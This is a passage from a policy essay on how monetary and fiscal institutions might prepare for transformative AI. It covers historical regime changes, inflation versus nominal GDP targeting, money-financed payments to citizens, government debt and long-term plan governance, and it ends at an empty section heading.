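Economists divide unemployment into a part that stronger demand can remove and a part that it can't. Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 7%, with two of the three extra points coming from weak demand and the third from automation replacing workers such as bookkeepers. Lower interest rates can bring unemployment down to 5%. If the central bank keeps cutting to get back to 4%, firms will compete for workers with the right skills, and wages and prices will rise faster while the bookkeepers remain out of work.

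The US made a similar mistake in the 1970s. When productivity growth slowed, officials overestimated how much the economy could produce and kept interest rates too low. Consumer price inflation passed 14% in 1980. With AI, officials could either overestimate or underestimate how much the economy can produce, because productivity and the lowest sustainable rate of unemployment might both rise.

Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, argues that AI makes it harder to tell temporary economic weakness from permanent change. He thinks central banks can keep their objectives but should rely less on the gap between actual and normal unemployment, and look more closely at firms' costs and prices. For example, if pay rises 4% and output per hour rises 3%, the labour cost of each product rises about 1%. Inflation of 3% would have to come partly from other costs or higher profit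 margins. If output per hour rose only 1%, labour costs alone could explain that inflation.

Job vacancies are another clue to whether unemployment comes from weak demand or from AI changing which skills firms need. Weak demand reduces vacancies in almost every occupation, while AI may leave many vacancies for nurses and electricians but hardly any for bookkeepers. Neither clue is conclusive, so a central bank that can't tell which is the cause should cut interest rates in small steps and stop if inflation starts to rise.

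The table below combines these arguments. It assumes the central bank keeps its inflation target, since replacing it would change the monetary regime. Officials should judge inflation by its likely course over the next year or two, because one month's figures can be misleading.

| Inflation | Employment | Likely situation | Central bank | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above target | Full | Investment boom, as in the US in autumn 2026 | Raise rates and watch for distress among indebted AI firms | Avoid extra stimulus and speed up the supply of power and equipment |
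| Above target | Weak | Early automation with small productivity gains | Bring inflation down gradually if people still expect it to fall, and faster if they don't | Subsidise employment or cut labour taxes, and pay for it with other taxes |
| On target | Full | Widely shared gains | Keep the policy rate close to the natural rate | Prepare measures but don't activate them |
| On target | Weak | Job losses concentrated in some occupations | Try small cuts and stop if inflation rises | Provide income support and training for the people affected |
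| Below target | Full | Productivity gains reaching customers as lower prices | Cut rates gradually | No stimulus needed |
| Below target | Weak | Automation slump or investment bust | Cut quickly, to zero if necessary, then buy bonds to lower long-term rates | Send money to households and subsidise employment |

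## How to prepare for a change of monetary regime

The inflation targets that guide central banks today may not last another 25 years. The classical gold standard lasted about 40 years and Bretton Woods about 25, and inflation targeting is now 36 years old. Faust and Leeper (2015) found no extended period in the same history that stood out as normal. A long-term plan should therefore allow for a change of regime even if AI proves less transformative than expected.

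### How earlier regimes ended

Under the gold standard, central banks promised to exchange their notes for a fixed weight of gold. Most of Europe ended that promise during the First World War, because governments needed to print and borrow far more than their gold could support. They had no replacement system ready and mostly planned to go back. Britain pushed wages and prices down for years so that it could return in 1925 at the old rate of $4.86 to the pound. That rate made British exports too expensive, and around a tenth of insured workers were unemployed for most of the decade. In the Depression, countries on gold risked losing their reserves if they cut interest rates. Those that left early, such as Britain and Sweden in 1931, generally recovered sooner than France, which stayed on gold until 1936.

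Sweden already had an alternative when it left the gold standard. In 1898 the economist Knut Wicksell had proposed that central banks stabilise the general level of prices instead of the price of gold. Sweden adopted that aim immediately, and its consumer prices stayed fairly steady over the next few years.

Planning for the Bretton Woods monetary system began unusually early. John Maynard Keynes in London and Harry Dexter White in Washington were drafting proposals in 1941, three years before the conference. Under the system they negotiated, other currencies had fixed rates against the dollar, and foreign governments could exchange dollars for American gold at $35 an ounce. During the 1960s foreign dollar claims outgrew the US gold stock, and in August 1971 President Nixon stopped the exchange. Nobody had a replacement system ready, and a new set of fixed rates collapsed by March 1973. In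 1974 an international committee gave up on designing a full replacement.

Currencies then had no agreed anchor, and oil prices were rising sharply. British inflation passed 25% in 1975. West Germany's central bank, which had begun announcing targets for money supply growth, brought inflation down from about 7% in 1974 to just over 4% in 1976. Both countries faced the same oil prices, so the lack of a new anchor probably explains part of Britain's higher inflation.

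Inflation targeting spread because it was available when other rules failed. In September 1992 speculators forced Britain out of a European system of fixed exchange rates. Three weeks later the government announced an inflation target, which it could do quickly because New Zealand and Canada already had one. The main strain came later, when decades of falling interest rates brought central banks in rich countries close to the zero lower bound, as *Deflation Forces and Inequality* (Tyers and Zhou, 2018) describes. After 2008 they improvised with huge bond purchases, and recovery was slow. In 2020 the Federal Reserve said it would make up for past periods of low inflation, but it dropped the idea in 2025 after prices had surged, and inflation targeting still has no agreed successor.

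Governments spent ten years preparing for the euro, from a committee report in 1989 to its launch in 1999. But they prepared for the launch and hardly at all for a member that couldn't pay its debts. When Greece couldn't pay in 2010, other governments had to create a rescue fund during the crisis. Greek output fell by about a quarter, and unemployment passed 27%. Better preparation would not have prevented all of that, because Greece's borrowing would have been too high under any rules.

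These few cases can't prove much, because war, oil prices and bank failures caused much of the damage. Still, the changes went more smoothly where someone had already drafted the next rules or another country had tried them.

### What AI could strain

Under inflation targeting, AI could push interest rates very low or very high. A large fall in the labour share could keep r* so low that central banks often hit the zero lower bound. Expectations of explosive growth could instead raise rates years before the growth arrives, because people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, pointed out that fear of extinction has the same effect, because people have no reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. A central bank therefore couldn't tell from high rates alone whether investors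 expected rapid growth or feared extinction. The researcher Caleb Maresca estimated, according to Blockworks, that a scramble for assets before transformative AI could raise one-year rates to between 10% and 16%.

Interest rates might also have less effect on jobs. Today a rate cut leads people to spend more, and firms hire to meet the demand. SEACEN's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy* (2026), from a research centre for Asian central banks, describes an economy in which firms meet extra demand by running more software. A cut would then work mainly by raising the prices of shares and other assets, which helps people who own them. Bossone goes further in *Towards a new monetary policy framework for the AI age*, arguing that AI may make the familiar rules of central banking obsolete.

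Fixed exchange rates and shared currencies face a different problem. If AI raised growth in the Netherlands to 6% and left Italy at 1%, no single interest rate would suit both. The same would be true of Denmark and the euro area if Denmark's economy took off while the krone was still pegged to the euro. In the model of *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026), dividing the world into rival blocs reduces welfare by the equivalent of 0.78% of consumption, and features specific to AI account for 0.30 percentage points of that. These losses are small, but the model starts from AI's present share of investment. In the same model, a central bank that responds to the exchange rate as well as to inflation gets steadier output but more variable inflation.

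### Machines that make machines

In his keynote, Korinek also considered a limiting case, in which machines can make more machines without human help. The natural interest rate is then

r* = A − δ

Here A is the number of new machines that each existing machine makes in a year, and δ is the share that wear out. Suppose 100 machines make 30 more and 10 wear out. An owner who leaves them running has 120 at the end of the year, so she won't lend them for less than 20 machines in interest, and r* is therefore 20%.

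In an ordinary economy, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last, which helps to keep r* low. A second oven, for example, adds little to a bakery with one baker. In Korinek's limiting case, machines do the baker's work too, so the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first, and r* stays high however many machines there are.

Machine-made goods keep getting cheaper in this economy, as long as AI remains under control. Whatever only people can provide, which Korinek calls the "human touch", stays scarce. Land would probably stay scarce too.

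The 20% return is measured in machines, but a saver may want something else. Suppose the price of a machine falls 15% a year relative to the price of a haircut. Someone who gives up 100 haircuts to buy machines and lends them out for a year gets back 20% more machines, which are then worth 100 × 1.20 × 0.85 = 102 haircuts, a return of 2%. The natural rate in this economy is 20% for a saver who wants more machines and 2% for one who wants haircuts, but a central bank sets a single rate.

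### One price index for different lives

A price index has the same weakness. Suppose the prices of machine-made goods halve in a year while rent and the prices of human services rise 10%.

| Household | Share spent on machine-made goods | Change in its cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| Young couple furnishing a home they own | 50% | −20% |
| Typical pensioner | 20% | −2% |
| Tenant who pays for care | 10% | +4% |

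All three figures are correct. A statistician could average them, but the tenant, whose bills had gone up, would be confused if the central bank reported deflation.

The average also changes as people respond to prices. If families don't buy much more of the cheap goods, those goods take up less of their budgets and count for less in the index. After some years, a central bank that targeted 2% inflation would mostly be targeting the price of care and rent. Statisticians also have the difficult task of deciding how much better this year's AI tutor is than last year's.

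### Choosing what to stabilise

The choice of rule depends on one relation:

1 + inflation = (1 + growth of spending) ÷ (1 + growth of output)

If output grows 15% in a year and spending grows 5%, prices fall about 9% (1.05 ÷ 1.15 = 0.913). To keep inflation at 2%, spending would have to grow about 17% (1.15 × 1.02 = 1.173).

A government that keeps the 2% target therefore accepts very fast growth in spending. The target is familiar, and millions of contracts assume it. The best-known objection comes from the economist George Selgin's book *Less Than Zero* (1997), which Jang discusses in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*. New money usually enters the economy through lending, so if a central bank creates it just to stop prices from falling, it pushes interest rates below their natural level, and firms start projects that make no sense once rates recover. Connolly (2026) blames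 such a policy for the house price bubble after 2000, when the Federal Reserve used low rates to prevent recession and deflation.

The economist Basil Halperin raised another objection in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He imagined a town with 100 firms, where one becomes more productive and can cut its price. If the central bank keeps average prices steady, the other 99 must raise theirs a little. All 100 firms then have to work out new prices and change their labels, when otherwise only one would have. This argument applies less well to transformative AI than to ordinary progress. If AI changed costs at nearly every firm, those firms would all have to change their prices anyway, and electronic shelf labels reduce the cost of doing so.

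A price-level target is stricter than an inflation target because the central bank must make up for its misses. If prices should rise 2% a year but don't rise at all in the first year, the bank aims for about 4% inflation in the second. Mark the Graph (2026), an economics blog, argues that a commitment to make up for misses helps at the zero lower bound, because people who expect higher inflation later have a reason to spend now. The rule works badly after a surprise jump in productivity. If prices fell 9% in the first year, the central bank would need about 14% inflation in the second to return to the target path.

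Nominal GDP is the value of everything an economy produces, unadjusted for inflation. A central bank that targets it keeps total spending on a steady path and lets prices fall when productivity rises. Jang reports that David Beckworth, an economist at the Mercatus Center, suggests spending growth of about 4% a year if AI raises output growth to 6%. Prices would then fall about 2% a year. A central bank with this target doesn't have to decide how much of a rise in spending is inflation, which is a large advantage if nobody trusts the price index. Halperin thinks research on sticky prices, wages, debts and information has mostly converged on a target like this.

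The case for nominal GDP targeting depends on wages following total spending, and AI could break that link. Suppose spending grows 5% in a year and the labour share falls from 55% to 50%. Total wages then fall by about 5%, from 55 to 52.5 for every 100 of initial spending, so employers must cut either pay or jobs. A target for average wages would avoid this, though the central bank might have to allow more inflation.

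Investment can also distort a target for total spending. If the target is 5% growth in an economy of 100, and AI companies raise their spending from 5 to 10, everyone else's spending can't grow. A target for household spending alone would be safer.

Nominal GDP figures come out quarterly and are later revised, so a central bank would often act on old information. An Econlib post that imagines the Fed's future suggests using a futures market. The Fed would sell unlimited contracts at a price that implies 5% growth in spending and buy them at one that implies 3%. If investors rushed to buy at the higher price, they would be betting that spending was growing too fast, and the Fed could tighten before official figures appeared. A market this important would tempt manipulators, so the central bank should probably treat it as a warning and not let it set policy.

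Falling prices are safe only if the neutral real interest rate, r*, is high enough. If prices fall 9% a year, a loan at 0% costs the borrower almost 10% in real terms. That is fine if r* is 20%, because the central bank can set its rate at about 10%. If r* is only 5%, the rate would have to be about minus 4%. Central banks have little room to cut below zero, so interest rates would stay far too high. Letting prices fall with productivity therefore suits an AI boom with high r*, but would be dangerous if frightened workers and rich owners were saving so much that r* was low.

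### Must governments issue money to people?

Giving new money to citizens is a means of reaching one of these targets. In April 2026 Elon Musk called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" through federal cheques and predicted that it would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would raise output far more than the money supply grew, according to Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026). Statement's *Can AI Really Bring Back Cheap Money?* quotes him making a stronger claim, that if AI massively raises output, "you actually MUST issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation". In June he proposed payments directly from the Treasury, according to Mullick's *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (2026).

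Part of his argument is correct. If output grows much faster than spending, prices fall, and a government could then create some money without pushing inflation above 2%. The amount depends almost entirely on how fast output grows. The table assumes a $30 trillion economy with 268 million adults. It also assumes that spending would otherwise grow 5% and that every new dollar adds a dollar to spending that year.

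| Growth of output | Inflation if spending grows 5% | Spending growth needed for 2% inflation | Room for new money, per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% | None |
| 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.6% | $640 |
| 6% | −0.9% | 8.1% | $3,500 |
| 10% | −4.5% | 12.2% | $8,100 |
| 15% | −8.7% | 17.3% | $13,800 |

If growth were 3.5%, the median that economists expect in 2050 after rapid AI progress, the money would come to $640 a year. Even with 15% growth, it would be slightly more than the $12,000 basic income that many people propose, which is not a high income for someone who has lost a salary.

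A government would have alternatives to paying households. It could let prices fall, as Selgin and Beckworth would. If it wanted 2% inflation, the central bank could also raise spending by cutting interest rates or buying bonds. But cheques to ordinary families would probably raise spending more reliably than bond purchases, because workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners of capital do. Chen argues that, for the same reason, money would circulate more slowly as income moved from wages to profits.

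There could still be inflation. People would spend part of the money on things that machines can't multiply, such as flats in central London, whose prices could rise quickly even while average prices fell. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist (2026) calls Musk's prediction possible but naïve. Officials could also overestimate how much output would grow. The US sent cheques to most households in 2020 and 2021 while the Federal Reserve bought government bonds on a huge scale. Inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, partly because of the extra spending and partly because of supply problems.

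Creating money has a cost for the state, because most of it ends up in commercial banks' accounts at the central bank, which pays interest on them. In the 15% case, the payments total $3.7 trillion. Interest on that would be about $150 billion a year at 4%, and about $740 billion at the 20% rates possible in Korinek's limiting case.

The most serious objection is that one payment can't both regulate spending and provide a dependable income. A central bank needs to be able to change the amount every few months, and to stop paying entirely if inflation rises. A displaced accountant who relied on the payment to cover her rent would then lose her income just as prices were rising. Lasting income support should therefore come from taxes, with money creation as a temporary addition when spending is too weak.

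### Debt when prices fall

Falling prices have accompanied both growth and depression. Selgin's favourite example of good deflation is the period from 1873 to 1896, when prices fell while output and real wages rose. Between 1929 and 1933, American prices fell by about a quarter because total spending almost halved, and millions lost their jobs. DeLong (1999) argued that deflation does more damage than an equal amount of inflation. His warning applies mainly to collapses in spending, but even the good deflation of the nineteenth century made debts harder to repay for the farmers who supported silver coinage in 1896.

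Steady growth in total spending protects the average borrower when prices fall, but not borrowers who lose their jobs. Loan repayments don't fall with prices, so a borrower's ability to make them depends on her income in dollars. Suppose a couple earns $100,000 a year and pays $24,000 a year on their mortgage. If their income rises 5% in line with total spending, the mortgage takes 22.9% of it instead of 24%, even if prices fall 9%. But if one of them loses a job to AI and their income falls to $60,000, the mortgage takes 40%.

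Governments borrow more than anyone, so the choice of rule would affect them immediately. Suppose the US government pays an average of 3.5% on its debt, which is 101% of GDP, and borrows only to pay the interest. If output grows 15% and the central bank holds inflation at 2%, the debt falls to about 89% of GDP in one year. If the central bank instead holds growth in total spending to 5%, the debt falls to just under 100%. A finance minister would have a strong reason to prefer the inflation target, even if another rule were better for the economy.

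The gain to the government would shrink as it refinanced its debt at higher rates. Halperin puts the average maturity of US government debt at about six years. Whether growth then outruns interest depends on how willing people are to shift their consumption between years, which economists measure with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution:

rise in real interest rate = rise in growth ÷ elasticity

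If the elasticity is 1, the real interest rate rises by as many points as growth. Halperin and his co-authors estimate 0.7. At 0.7, a rise in growth from 2.5% to 15% would raise the real interest rate by about 18 points, to more than 20%, well above the growth rate. Debt of 100% of GDP would then increase by about five points of GDP a year even if taxes covered all spending except interest. The estimate is uncertain, and nobody has observed growth that fast in a rich country, but a treasury can't count on growth from AI to pay off its debts.

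Countries without an AI boom could suffer most. Capital moves across borders, so high American interest rates would raise these countries' borrowing costs without raising their tax revenue. Halperin compares this with the early 1980s, when high US rates contributed to debt crises in Latin America. If American prices were also falling, a country whose government owed dollars would have to export more goods to earn each dollar.

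### The case for keeping the regime

Most economists don't expect growth anywhere near 15%. *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), puts the median estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth at about 0.5 percentage points a year. If growth rose from 2.5% to 3%, spending would need to grow 5.1% instead of 4.6% to keep inflation at 2%, which any competent central bank could manage. The bulletin recommends that central banks move gradually and respond to data as it arrives.

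Investors also do not seem to expect explosive growth. Halperin noted in March 2026 that the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal range. He argued that the rate would be much higher if investors expected growth of 30% within a few decades. He added that a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect this way, so bond markets are better evidence against explosive growth than against a strong boom.

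The evidence of lower inflation is thin too. Lichtenberg (2026) lists Marc Andreessen, a leader of the Federal Reserve's task force on productivity and jobs, among the investors who promote AI as a force for lower prices. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president says he is optimistic about AI but finds the data on a lasting rise in productivity growth inconclusive. Even a real improvement might not last. Bank Underground's *Is higher productivity inflationary or disinflationary?* (2026), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, first considers a temporary rise in productivity, which lowers inflation only temporarily.

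Deutsche Bank's economists tested the idea by asking three AI models for forecasts. In all three forecasts, the most likely result over five years was a reduction in inflation of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. This is weak evidence, since the models learned mostly from what economists had already written.

Changing the inflation target has drawbacks too. With US inflation still above 2%, a government that announced a new target now would look as if it were excusing the failure to meet the current one. Keeping the current target is therefore the right choice in late 2026. But this argument assumes growth of 3% or 4%, so it offers little guidance for the explosive scenario.

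### What governments can prepare now

Central banks can study alternatives while keeping their present target. Canada has a good routine for this. Its government and central bank renew the inflation target every five years, and before the 2021 renewal the bank compared it with several other rules, including price-level and nominal GDP targets. The Federal Reserve also reviews its strategy about every five years, but its last two reviews excluded its 2% inflation target. Legislators could require a full review if output grew more than 5% a year for two years running. The review would start a debate rather than automatically change the target, so a single unusual year would do little harm.

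A milder step is to use nominal GDP as a check on existing policy, as Ireland's *Targeting Nominal GDP* recommends for the Fed. Beckworth's version sets a benchmark for spending growth by adding 2 percentage points to an estimate of how fast the economy can grow. If the benchmark is 4.5% and spending keeps growing at 7%, demand is probably too strong, whatever officials say about productivity.

Better price measures would be useful in every scenario. Statistical agencies could publish separate indexes for machine-made goods, human services and housing, and report inflation for different types of household. Britain already publishes cost indexes for groups such as pensioners and tenants. The new series need to start early, because officials can't judge an unusual year without data from earlier years.

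Legislatures need to pass laws granting emergency powers before a crisis. Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, suggested a workable design for money-financed payments in 2016. Congress would create a special Treasury account at the Federal Reserve. The Fed would decide how much new money to put into it, and Congress would decide how to spend it. A cap and an expiry date would limit abuse. In the euro area, the treaty bans central banks from financing governments, and lawyers disagree about whether payments to citizens would be legal, so governments should seek legal advice before a crisis.

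Central banks may also need tools for when interest rates are too low for ordinary cuts. Rogoff argues that they should prepare for properly negative rates. This would take time, because people can avoid negative rates by holding cash. He would also add an escape clause to inflation targets, so that a central bank could depart from its target temporarily without abandoning it.

Debt contracts take longest to change, and old ones can obstruct a new regime. Many American contracts before 1933 let lenders demand payment in gold dollars. When the government raised the price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, those borrowers would have owed 69% more if Congress had not already cancelled the clauses. The Supreme Court upheld the cancellation by a single vote in 1935.

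Bonds that pay more when nominal GDP grows quickly and less when it doesn't would protect governments from misjudging that growth in either direction, but their wording matters. In 2005 Argentina issued securities tied to its growth. It later changed how it calculated GDP, and in 2023 it lost a case in London that cost it about €1.3 billion. Wording matters for inflation-linked debt too. The US guarantees that holders of its inflation-protected bonds will get back at least the original sum at maturity, so the Treasury would gain much less from falling prices than Britain, which gives no such guarantee.

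The end of LIBOR is a better model. This interest rate was the reference for loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Regulators warned in 2017 that it would probably disappear after 2021, and lenders began to name a replacement in new contracts. In 2022 Congress supplied one for old American contracts that had none, and the main dollar rates ended in June 2023 with little disruption. Governments could ask for long-term contracts tied to a price index to name a replacement in case statisticians stop publishing the index or change it fundamentally. A 30-year contract signed in 2027 will run until 2057, so the clause is worth adding soon.

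## How to assign, rehearse and keep the plan over a generation

For 25 years, someone has to keep the scenarios current, certify the triggers, maintain the payment software and remind lenders about contract clauses. In a good year none of this work seems necessary, and officials will drop it unless the law requires one of them to continue it.

### Who could own the plan

The finance ministry is the obvious owner of the plan because it would have to fund it. It already forecasts revenue and checks other ministries' spending proposals. But it works to a yearly budget, and a plan that commits it to pay out whenever employment falls below a threshold takes away some of its control over spending. It may therefore set the thresholds so low that employment will hardly ever fall below them.

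A prime minister's or president's office can make ministries work together, which matters because taxes, benefits and training usually belong to different ones. But each new leader reorganises the office and moves its staff to the latest crisis.

Independent fiscal bodies last longer. The US Congressional Budget Office dates from 1974 and the main Dutch planning bureau from 1945. Such bodies could tell the public whether the government was keeping the plan up to date, but they have no power to carry it out. British law forbids the Office for Budget Responsibility to analyse alternatives to government policy, so it could report that tax revenue from wages was shrinking but not whether a land tax should replace it.

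Central banks have skilled staff and some independence from elections. Kevin Warsh said the Federal Reserve's job was to understand AI's economic effects, not to promote or oppose AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Pits AI Benefits Against Economic Disruption*. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, has urged society to prepare for disruption and warned that the US labour share had fallen to a record low of 52.8% by mid-2026 (Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*). But a central bank can't levy taxes or retrain anyone, and if it decided who got help, voters could not remove the officials responsible.

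A plan that belongs to parliament has a better chance of surviving a change of government, because parliament includes the opposition, but a parliamentary committee can't run something like a payment system. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and the government sends it a report on long-term questions once every term.

The law should probably make the finance minister responsible for the plan and require the fiscal body to publish a yearly audit of it. The central bank can supply forecasts and the benefits agency can rehearse the payments, but the finance minister should still answer for the whole plan. If several bodies shared that responsibility, each could assume that another was doing the work.

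### What existed in late 2026

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. It left effects on workers and the economy to the Department of Labor, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

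The Force has to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so economic questions could still come up. But the White House established the Force for only 120 days, so it will end in mid-February 2027 unless Trump extends it.

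| Body | Main task | Does its remit cover the economy? |
|---|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | Security risks, reporting by AI companies, enforcement | Hardly |
| US Justice Department task force | Misuse of AI by criminals and foreign states | No |
| Federal Reserve task force on productivity and jobs | AI's effects on output and employment | Yes, as a guide to monetary policy |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing advanced models for dangerous abilities | Hardly |
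| UK AI and the Future of Work Unit | Tracking AI's effects on jobs and advising ministers | Yes, but it controls no taxes or benefits |
| Singapore's National AI Council | Directing the national AI strategy | Mostly adoption and growth |

The Justice Department's task force dates from 5 November, two days after the midterms (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Britain announced its unit for AI and work in January 2026, and Singapore's prime minister said the next month that he would chair the new council. Singapore had begun an economic review in 2025, with a committee on how restructuring affects workers and firms. Its deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, admitted in November that the government might not be able to protect every job (The Business Times' *AI can ‘lift or remove the junior worker’* (2026)). Singapore offers little evidence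 on how to keep a plan going through changes of government, because the same party has governed it since 1959.

None of these bodies has a duty to keep a costed plan for a lasting fall in wages or tax revenue. The economists Glenn Hubbard and Luke Pardue argued in Mint that the Super Intelligence Force should coordinate the economic transition as well as the response to threats. Their precedent is the Committee for Economic Development, which American business leaders founded in 1942, three years before the war ended, to prepare for the return to a peacetime economy. It is a good example of starting early, but the Force is probably the wrong body to coordinate the transition. Its leaders work mainly on security, law enforcement and federal staffing, and a 25-year plan would far outlast its 120 days.

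### RAND's crisis games

Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games in which players responded to an economic or social crisis caused by AGI. A typical game had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players came from the US, Europe and Asia. Some had held government posts, and others worked in business, civil society, think tanks or AI policy. The games used RAND's "Day After" method, in which players start in the middle of a plausible crisis and work out what it means and what to do. Note-takers recorded each discussion on a standard form, and staff combined the notes with an internal AI tool, then checked the result.

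In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than benefits, retraining or job programmes could respond. They also found the tax system unsuited to an economy where output grows without employment. They could not resolve the dilemma that fast adoption could destabilise the country while slow adoption could mean falling behind China.

RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and creating emergency fiscal tools that take effect when job displacement crosses a threshold. A legislature would set the payment, the trigger and a spending limit in advance, so that the treasury could pay without another vote. With a limit of $100 billion, for example, the US could pay 10 million people $1,000 a month for ten months while Congress debated what to do next. RAND also wants governments to test AI systems themselves instead of relying on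 the companies' reports, and to run trials of shorter working weeks, basic income and national service before a crisis.

Games like these are good at exposing gaps. If no player knows who can order a payment, the government has something to fix whether or not AGI ever arrives. But the games can't show how likely the crisis is, because RAND chose it. The warning that AGI could displace workers very quickly partly restates the game's premise. The former officials playing the game also don't have to face voters or find the money.

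A two-hour discussion also can't show whether the software works, but a benefits agency could test it by sending $1 to 100,000 volunteers and counting how many receive it within a week. The payments themselves would cost $100,000, and the agency would learn from the failures which records to repair.

### A plan for the wrong disease

Britain was proud of its pandemic plan before Covid-19, but the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The plan dated from 2011 and assumed influenza. It focused on coping with illness and deaths and gave little thought to stopping the spread. When a coronavirus arrived, ministers abandoned the plan and improvised a lockdown.

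Officials had also rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in 2016, in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, but by June 2020 the government had completed work on only eight. A smaller 2016 exercise, Alice, involved a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that officials did not follow up. The government then moved staff from pandemic work to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

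Sudden mass unemployment is the AI crisis most people imagine, so governments may prepare only for that, as pandemic planners did for influenza. But the problem could instead be a long fall in hiring and pay while unemployment stays low, or a loss of revenue as profits move abroad. A plan that only extended unemployment benefits would fail in either case. Officials should therefore rehearse at least two very different scenarios and ask outsiders to challenge the plan's assumptions.

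Hallett recommended that the government hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish the findings within three months and publish an action plan within six. An AI plan could copy that timetable and assign a named official and a deadline to repair each weakness found. The fiscal body's yearly audit should list overdue repairs.

### Canada's pension plan

Canada has kept a long-term economic plan working for nearly 30 years. In the mid-1990s its chief actuary warned that the fund behind the Canada Pension Plan would run out by 2015 and that contributions might have to rise from under 6% of covered pay to more than 14%. In 1997 the federal government and most provinces agreed to raise contributions to 9.9% by 2003 and have an independent board invest the money. By 2025 the fund held more than C$700 billion.

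The agreement requires finance ministers to review the plan every three years, using the actuary's figures. If contributions are too low and the ministers can't agree on a remedy, contributions rise automatically to cover part of the gap and pensions stop rising with prices. Workers and pensioners would both lose, so ministers have a strong reason to agree. Major changes need the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces, together containing at least two-thirds of the population. The plan has survived both Liberal and Conservative governments, although Alberta's government has spent years considering whether to leave.

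Britain's pandemic plan had no such default, so nothing happened when officials ignored it. A similar default for AI might start extra unemployment benefits automatically if ministers missed a review while employment was low. Pensions are easier to plan for, though, because an actuary can count the people who will retire in 2050, while nobody knows which jobs AI will do by then. An AI plan therefore needs reviews on fixed dates and an extra one whenever an important indicator moves sharply.

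### Too early or too late

As long as AI is a minor issue, politicians can discuss a plan calmly. A programmer, a nurse and a landlord don't yet know which of them will need help, so they can more easily agree on fair rules. But few voters will reward a minister for planning this early. The Strategist described its readers' societies in 2025 as "complacent or politically paralysed".

If AI became the central political question, ministers would have strong reasons to act, but each party would want its own remedies in the plan. The pandemic shows how quickly parties can divide over a crisis. In March 2020 the US Senate approved a $2 trillion relief package by 96 votes to 0. A year later, another $1.9 trillion package passed with no Republican votes. An AI crisis might divide the parties sooner, because people would blame particular companies and the politicians close to them.

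The US was somewhere between these two stages in late 2026. The Super Intelligence Force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). Clayton's group was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly (Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it had no lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

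Her objection is right, but a divided government is unlikely to agree on a basic income or a new capital tax. It could more plausibly agree to improve statistics, replace old payment software and require a review every three years. Officials could also estimate the cost of both parties' proposals and keep them ready. Whichever party held power in a crisis would then at least know what its preferred measures would cost and how long they would take.

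### How to bind successors

An ordinary law usually binds a later government only until that government has the votes to repeal it. Britain's Climate Change Act, passed almost unanimously in 2008, requires governments to set limits on emissions years in advance and created an independent committee to advise on them. Governments of both main parties kept the system, but in 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the act. Even so, a party that wants to abandon the duty has to say so in public and win a vote.

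Money set aside in a fund is easier to take. In 2001 Ireland began saving 1% of national income a year for future pensions, and the law barred withdrawals until 2025. When its banks failed, the government changed the law and used about €20.7 billion from the fund to rescue them. It may have had little choice, but a government that saves for an AI shock should expect its successors to spend the money on whatever emergency comes first.

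Sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, suit emergency powers and temporary taxes but are a poor fit for routine work. Trade Adjustment Assistance closed to new applicants because Congress let it lapse, and a plan's data and payment systems could disappear the same way. It is better to make those systems permanent and set a date to review them.

One objection to all these methods is that they tie future voters to old guesses. Thomas Jefferson made a strong version of this objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not burden the next. From mortality tables, he calculated that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that constant expiry would make property and contracts insecure, and that later generations benefit from some of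 the debts they inherit.

A 25-year plan lasts too long by Jefferson's rule, because every voter under 43 in 2051 will have been too young to vote in 2026. His objection is strongest against fixed benefits, tax rates and lists of safe occupations, which could all be wrong within five years. It is much weaker against duties to collect data, hold exercises and publish a review, because these help later voters change the plan. The law should therefore make those duties hard to abandon, while keeping the benefits, tax rates and lists easy to amend.

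### The companies' influence

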